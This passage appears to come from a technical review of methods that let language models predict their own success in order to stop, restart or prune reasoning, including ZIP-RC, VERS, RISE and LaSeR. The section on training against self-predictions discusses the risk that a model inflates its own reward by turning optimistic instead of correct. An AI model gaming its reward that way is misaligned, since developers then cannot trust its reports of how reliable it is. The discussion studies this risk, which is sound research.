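### Predicting whether a restart would do better

In *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute* (2024), Manvi, Singh and Ermon trained Llama 3.1 8B to make a prediction closer to the difference the rule needs. They sampled two responses to each of many real user prompts and scored both with an existing reward model. After each response, they added the question "Would you do better if you started over?" The training target was "No" if the response scored at least as high as the other, and "Yes" if it scored lower. They repeated this with responses cut off at random points, so the model also learned to answer the question partway through a response.

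The prediction is the probability of "No" divided by the total probability of "Yes" and "No". On a problem with 0/1 rewards, a restart does better only if the current attempt fails and the new one succeeds, so the ideal prediction is $1 - (1 - V)V_0$, where $V_0$ is the value of the question alone. In the counting problem, $V_0$ is 0.375, so the prediction should be 0.67 after the wrong total of 53 and 0.91 after the model notices the double counting. If the model never solves a problem, the prediction should be 1, because starting over wouldn't help.

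When used to decide which questions should get more samples, the original reward model did not do significantly better than choosing at random. A reward model can rank responses, but it doesn't take into account whether the model generating them could improve on them.

A program used the trained predictions in two ways. In the first, it kept sampling answers to a GSM8K problem until one scored above a threshold, then returned the highest-scoring answer. A single sample was right 84.2% of the time.

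| Threshold | Average samples | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 1.2 | 89.2% |
| 0.96 | 1.9 | 89.9% |
| 0.98 | 3.7 | 90.8% |
| 1.00 | 16 | 91.0% |

An ordinary reward model trained on the same comparisons reached 87.7% with 16 samples. The striking result in the first row may not be due entirely to the predictions, because the program always took the most likely token in its first answer and added randomness only in later ones. Manvi and colleagues found that this schedule helped most at low thresholds.

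In the second use, the program started 16 responses to each prompt in AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and dropped the worst three quarters after 128 tokens. This cut the average number of tokens per prompt from 7,259 to 3,220, while the win rate against GPT-4 fell only from 33.8% to 33.2%.

In both cases, the program acts on the model's prediction. The model never continues from its own "Yes" or "No", so the prediction cannot change how it reasons.

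### Predicting reward and length at every token

Asking the model a question partway through its answer interrupts the text. *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces ZIP-RC, a method that instead predicts the final reward and remaining length at every token, with no extra pass through the model. A model's vocabulary usually contains reserved tokens that it never writes, but its last layer still computes a logit for each of them. ZIP-RC arranges these tokens in a grid, where each cell stands for a range of final reward and a range of remaining length, and uses their logits to give each cell a probability. The program then blocks the reserved tokens so that the model cannot write them.

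The training data consists of two sampled attempts at each of roughly 50,000 mathematics problems. At every token, the model is trained to predict the cell that matches how the attempt ended, with a learned verifier's score for the finished answer as the reward. A second term in the loss penalises any change in the model's ordinary token probabilities, which discourages the model from acting differently as a result of learning to predict its success.

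For Qwen3-1.7B, the prediction at the end of an attempt correctly classified 88% of answers as right or wrong and identified 82% of the wrong answers. Predictions at the start were much less accurate. Their total variation distance from the results of 256 attempts per problem was 0.46, which means that 46% of the probability was in the wrong cells, though some of this comes from sampling noise in the 256 attempts. The reported accuracy results cover the start and end of attempts, but a stopping rule depends most on predictions in the middle.

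When the researchers trained only the output layer, the model caught only 12% of its wrong answers. Information about whether an answer was wrong was therefore not easy to read from the original model's final hidden state, and most of the ability came from retraining the rest of the network. Probes have done better, but they can read earlier layers, so the results don't conflict.

#### From predictions to a decision

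The program extends the stopping rule to several attempts at once. It chooses which attempts to continue, and whether to start new ones, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i Z_i\big] - \beta\Big(\alpha \sum_i \mathbb{E}[L_i] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i L_i\big]\Big)$$

where $Z_i$ is the final score of attempt $i$ and $L_i$ is its remaining length. The sum measures total computation, the longest length measures waiting time, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their weights.

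The first term shows why a single expected value is not enough. If every finished attempt would score 0.5, a second attempt adds nothing. If half would score 0.9 and half 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the better of two attempts scores 0.7 on average, so a second attempt adds 0.2. The program can also plan to abandon attempts that run long, so it takes less compute to start several in case a good one finishes early.

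These are the accuracies on AIME 2024 at roughly matched cost. The two LFM2 models are small mathematics models from Liquid AI.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | LFM2-1.2B | LFM2-350M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 53.1% | 49.6% | 26.9% |
| Vote weighted by the model's own scores | 59.4% | 55.1% | 31.4% |
| ZIP-RC, dropping attempts below 0.4 | 43.3% | 57.5% | 21.7% |
| ZIP-RC, full rule | 65.8% | 60.9% | 38.8% |

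The method in the third row uses the same kind of prediction as the one in the fourth, but for two of the models it did worse than a plain majority vote. A value estimate can therefore make results worse if the rule for using it is poor.

The measure used to match the methods favours ZIP-RC somewhat. It gives waiting time a weight of 0.9 and total computation 0.1, and ZIP-RC could start up to eight attempts while the majority vote had three. The paper also gives one value of this measure for each method across all benchmarks, although ZIP-RC uses more computation on hard problems, so its value on AIME alone may have been higher. On a mixture of four benchmarks, mostly easier problems, ZIP-RC scored 1.2 points higher than the majority vote with Qwen3-1.7B. Manvi and colleagues also report that ZIP-RC beat majority voting when only total computation counted.

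### State of Thought's stopping controller

In *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged and train a controller with only 582 parameters. After each sentence of reasoning, the controller receives four numbers computed from the model's internal activity. They measure how concentrated that activity is, how far it has moved since the last sentence, whether it is still moving in the same direction, and how uncertain the model is about the next token.

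One part of the controller selects which earlier sentences to keep in the text the model reads next. The other uses a weighted sum of the four numbers to decide whether to stop. The researchers trained it on recorded traces with approximate labels for whether the reasoning should have continued, so its output is a tendency to stop rather than a chance of success.

With Llama-3.1-8B, State of Thought scored 81.8% on GSM8K, compared with 80.8% for ordinary step-by-step prompting and 83.6% for a majority vote. On MATH it scored 64.8%, against 64.2% for step-by-step prompting. It used an average of 256 tokens per problem across these two benchmarks and DROP, a reading test with numerical questions, compared with 272 for step-by-step prompting.

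The paper's much larger average gains come from other tests, where some of the baselines look faulty. On FOLIO, a logic test with three possible answers, step-by-step prompting scored 4.9%, when guessing would score about 33%. Failure to give answers in the expected format is a likelier explanation than poor reasoning. The results also combine the effects of stopping and of selecting sentences, so they do not show how much stopping contributes.

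The controller is a separate program with fixed weights, and the language model has learned nothing about when to stop. Gong and colleagues still call this reasoning endogenous because the controller reads the model's internal state.

### What thinking after a settled answer is worth

All of these rules depend on how much a model gains by continuing. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, measured this directly for Qwen3-1.7B on 387 questions, nearly all from GSM8K and chosen to include many hard ones. At each paragraph break, a program asked the model for its current answer, and it treated the answer as settled when four in a row agreed. This took about 540 tokens in the median case. The model then continued from exactly the same text in several ways:

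| After the answer settles | Accuracy | Further thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Return the settled answer | 39.5% | 0 |
| End the thinking and write an answer | 49.4% | 0 |
| Keep thinking | 53.2% | 2,388 |
| Keep thinking, with steering | 53.0% | 588 |

Continuing to think raised accuracy by 3.9 points compared with stopping (95% interval 0.5 to 7.3). Under the stopping rule, continuing is worthwhile if the penalty per 1,000 tokens is below about 0.016. More thinking can therefore still help after the answer has stabilized. The ten-point gap between the first two rows also shows that the model corrected many stable answers while writing out its solution.

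The last row comes from VERS, a steering method that uses one model to describe a hidden state in words and another to turn a description back into a hidden state. Vitenko took descriptions that came just before expressions of doubt, replaced their predictions with ones in which the solution continues, and averaged the resulting changes into one direction. Adding this direction at paragraph breaks shortened the later thinking by 75%, with almost the same accuracy. The interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −3.2 to +2.7 points, so a moderate loss is still possible.

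Such savings should be compared with those from simply prompting the model to solve problems concisely. On the full GSM8K test, VERS saved 45.8% of tokens and lost 0.8 points of accuracy, while the concise prompt saved 34.9% and lost 0.1 points. On competition problems, VERS lost 7 points, presumably because the model needs more of its checks there.

#### Finding the checks that matter

A good controller would keep the useful checks and skip the rest. In 1,000 traces on harder problems, Vitenko found that 1.8% of the model's episodes of doubt turned a wrong answer into a right one, while 41% began with a right answer and kept it. A probe on the hidden state predicted whether a useful episode was about to start with an AUC of 0.84.

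Using this probe to switch off the steering before useful checks worked no better than switching it off at random equally often. Accuracy was 1.0 point lower, which could be due to chance, and the saving in tokens fell from 29.5% to 20.1%. The rarity of useful checks may explain this. If only 1.8% of checks are useful, and a probe flags three quarters of those and one quarter of the others, about 95% of the checks it flags are useless. A probe with a seemingly high AUC can therefore be too inaccurate for deciding when to switch off the steering.

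Vitenko also tested DEER, which prompts the model for a trial answer whenever it writes "Wait" and ends the thinking if the model's confidence in that answer is above 0.95. On 400 MATH problems, DEER used 37.6% fewer tokens, but accuracy fell by 2.9 points. Relying only on confidence in the current answer may reduce accuracy because, in the continuation test, some answers that looked finished still improved.

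### Bursts of backtracking

The text of a trace may also show when revision has stopped helping. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) studied 6,000 Qwen3-8B traces, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. The same model, with its thinking mode off, rated every line from 0 to 100 for how strongly that line revised earlier work.

On AIME 2024, the first moderate backtrack came after about 2,000 words in the typical correct trace and 3,000 in the typical wrong one, so early backtracking was not a bad sign. But wrong traces kept backtracking. In the last twentieth of a trace, 21% to 25% of lines were moderate backtracks if the answer was wrong, compared with 4% to 5% if it was right. Wrong traces also averaged 4.7 bursts (groups of backtracks less than about 500 words apart), compared with 1.9 for correct traces. The same pattern appeared, sometimes more weakly, with two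 other models and on other mathematics and science questions.

These averages pool attempts at different problems, so differences in difficulty could produce much of the pattern, as Bulut found with early probes. The same within-problem comparison would be a good check, since there are 100 attempts at each problem. Even within a problem, bursts could be a symptom of an attempt that is already going to fail, in which case suppressing them would not make it succeed.

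The researchers then trained a rule that reads the backtracking so far and stops attempts that seem likely to fail. They tested it by replaying finished traces and scoring the ones that the rule kept. On AIME 2024, where keeping everything scored 73.2%, the results were:

| Words before the decision | Traces stopped | Score with the rule | Score keeping only traces that finish by then |
|---|---|---|---|
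| 2,000 | 21.7% | 73.5% | 10.0% |
| 5,000 | 64.6% | 68.2% | 45.7% |
| 8,000 | 42.7% | 73.9% | 71.9% |
| 12,000 | 26.8% | 79.4% | 80.6% |

The rule easily beats an early length limit, but that is a weak baseline. Stopping the same share of traces at random would leave a score of about 73%, so the rule shows no clear advantage until 12,000 words, and at that point a plain length limit does slightly better. But the scoring may understate how well the rule works. The 10.0% in the first row is exactly 3 of 30 problems, which suggests that a problem scores zero when none of its traces remain.

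### Training one model to solve problems and judge its answers

Reinforcement learning can train a model to judge its own solutions while it learns to solve problems. *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called RISE. In each round, the model writes solutions and a program scores them. The model then receives some of these solutions in new prompts, and must criticise each one and predict its score. It earns a reward if its prediction matches the program's score, and PPO trains it on both tasks together.

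The researchers compared this with the same training on solving alone, averaging over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Qwen2.5 model | Solving accuracy, without / with RISE | Self-judging accuracy, without / with RISE | RISE answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0% / 24.4% | 26.8% / 74.5% | 75.6% |
| 3B | 32.5% / 33.5% | 35.8% / 74.3% | 66.5% |
| 7B | 41.7% / 42.9% | 46.6% / 69.2% | 57.1% |

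The last column, derived from the solving accuracy, is a useful baseline because a model could score about that much by calling all its answers wrong. By this standard, the smallest model learned little more than to call its answers wrong, while the largest beat the baseline by 12 points. Without RISE, self-judging accuracy was close to solving accuracy, as it would be if the models called nearly all their answers right. Much of the improvement therefore came from correcting overconfidence.

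RISE also offers some evidence that self-judging affects ordinary reasoning. Words such as "verify" and "recheck" became slightly more common in the solutions of the two larger models. The 7B model's solutions that contained such words were right 6.5 points more often than solutions with such words from the model trained only to solve problems. But these last two models may use the words on different problems, and more checking doesn't require an estimate of success, since the model could have carried over a habit from the judging task.

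#### A score from one unused token

In RISE, the model has to write a second response to judge the first. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, read the judgment from a single token. After the model finishes its answer, a program looks up the probability that the model gives to one reserved token as the next token, $z$, and computes

$$r = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x, y) - c\big)$$

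Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ is the answer, and $c$ is the average log-probability of that token in the original model. For Qwen2.5-7B, $c$ is −23 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The token's probability therefore starts at about one in ten billion, a score of 0. Training keeps it there after wrong answers and raises it to about one in 440,000, a score of 1, after right ones. Both probabilities are so small that they barely affect what the model writes.

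The formula comes from the same identity that links an optimal policy to its soft values. That identity normally leaves the level of the value unknown, but here the unknown term is almost zero because the reserved token is so unlikely in the original model. The formula therefore gives the reward directly.

On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42.7% of problems with LaSeR and 41.8% with GRPO alone. Its self-judging score rose from 49.2 to 79.6, close to the 80.0 of a separate reward model with 72 billion parameters. This score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy in judging right answers and its accuracy in judging wrong ones, so a model that judges every answer wrong gets zero. That makes it stronger evidence than the RISE figures that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones. On general knowledge and science questions, LaSeR's scores separated right answers from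 wrong ones less well.

RISE and LaSeR both score finished answers, so a model cannot use either score to change its approach partway through an answer. The scores improve the final choice when an outside program uses them to weight a vote.

### When a model trains against its own predictions

Using a model's self-prediction as a reward is risky because the model could get more reward by becoming optimistic instead of correct. LaSeR provides a mild test of this risk, since after a warm-up only 10% of each advantage comes from the model's own score and 90% comes from the real result. For Qwen2.5-7B, solving accuracy was 42.7% with this mixture and 41.1% without it, while self-judging scores were almost equal, at 79.6 and 79.9. For two other models, both measures differed by less than one point.

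Small amounts of self-reward did no visible harm, but the real results were correcting the score throughout training. The tests measured whether the score fell on the right side of 0.5, but did not check calibration. On general questions, where the scores were less accurate, Yang and colleagues found that mixing in self-reward made the model worse, and they left it out.

Predictions can also become outdated without such pressure, because value depends on the current policy. Liu and colleagues tested this by training a model to judge its own solutions using ones saved from an earlier run instead of its latest ones. The model solved problems about as accurately as before, but its accuracy in judging its own solutions dropped significantly. A developer who trains a model further would therefore have to keep training its predictor too.

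### Rewarding progress during a trace

Meta reinforcement fine-tuning (Qu et al., 2025) tries to change how the model itself uses its thinking. It divides a reasoning trace into segments and measures, after each one, how often the model would be right if it had to answer immediately. The model receives the change in this success rate from one segment to the next as a bonus on top of the final reward.

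If the chance of a right answer is 0.2 at first, 0.6 after one stretch and still 0.6 after the next, the first stretch earns a bonus of 0.4 and the second earns none, even if the attempt succeeds. With equal weights, the bonuses across a trace add up to the final chance minus the starting one, so a model cannot collect extra reward by making mistakes and undoing them. Qu and colleagues report that accuracy improved two to three times as much as with a reward for the final answer alone, and that token efficiency was about 1.5 times as high.

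After this training, no outside program has to make decisions for the model, because the model's own behavior has changed. But like a policy trained with a critic, the model may not have learned to estimate its chance of success, because only the training program measures that chance.

Imitation training can change a model's behavior in a similar way. Vitenko fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the shortest correct solutions it had written under steering. Without steering, the fine-tuned model used 33.2% fewer tokens on a mixed set of MATH problems and lost 0.85 points of accuracy. On harder problems it used 28.7% fewer tokens and lost 1.44 points. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on its shortest unsteered solutions instead saved almost no tokens.

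A more direct method would have the model write its predicted chance of success into the trace, where later tokens can depend on it, and would penalize longer thinking. Researchers could then change the written number and see whether the model stops sooner or tries another approach. None of the methods described here does this. In ZIP-RC, the program keeps the prediction out of the text; in LaSeR, the prediction comes after the answer; and in RISE, it is part of a separate response.
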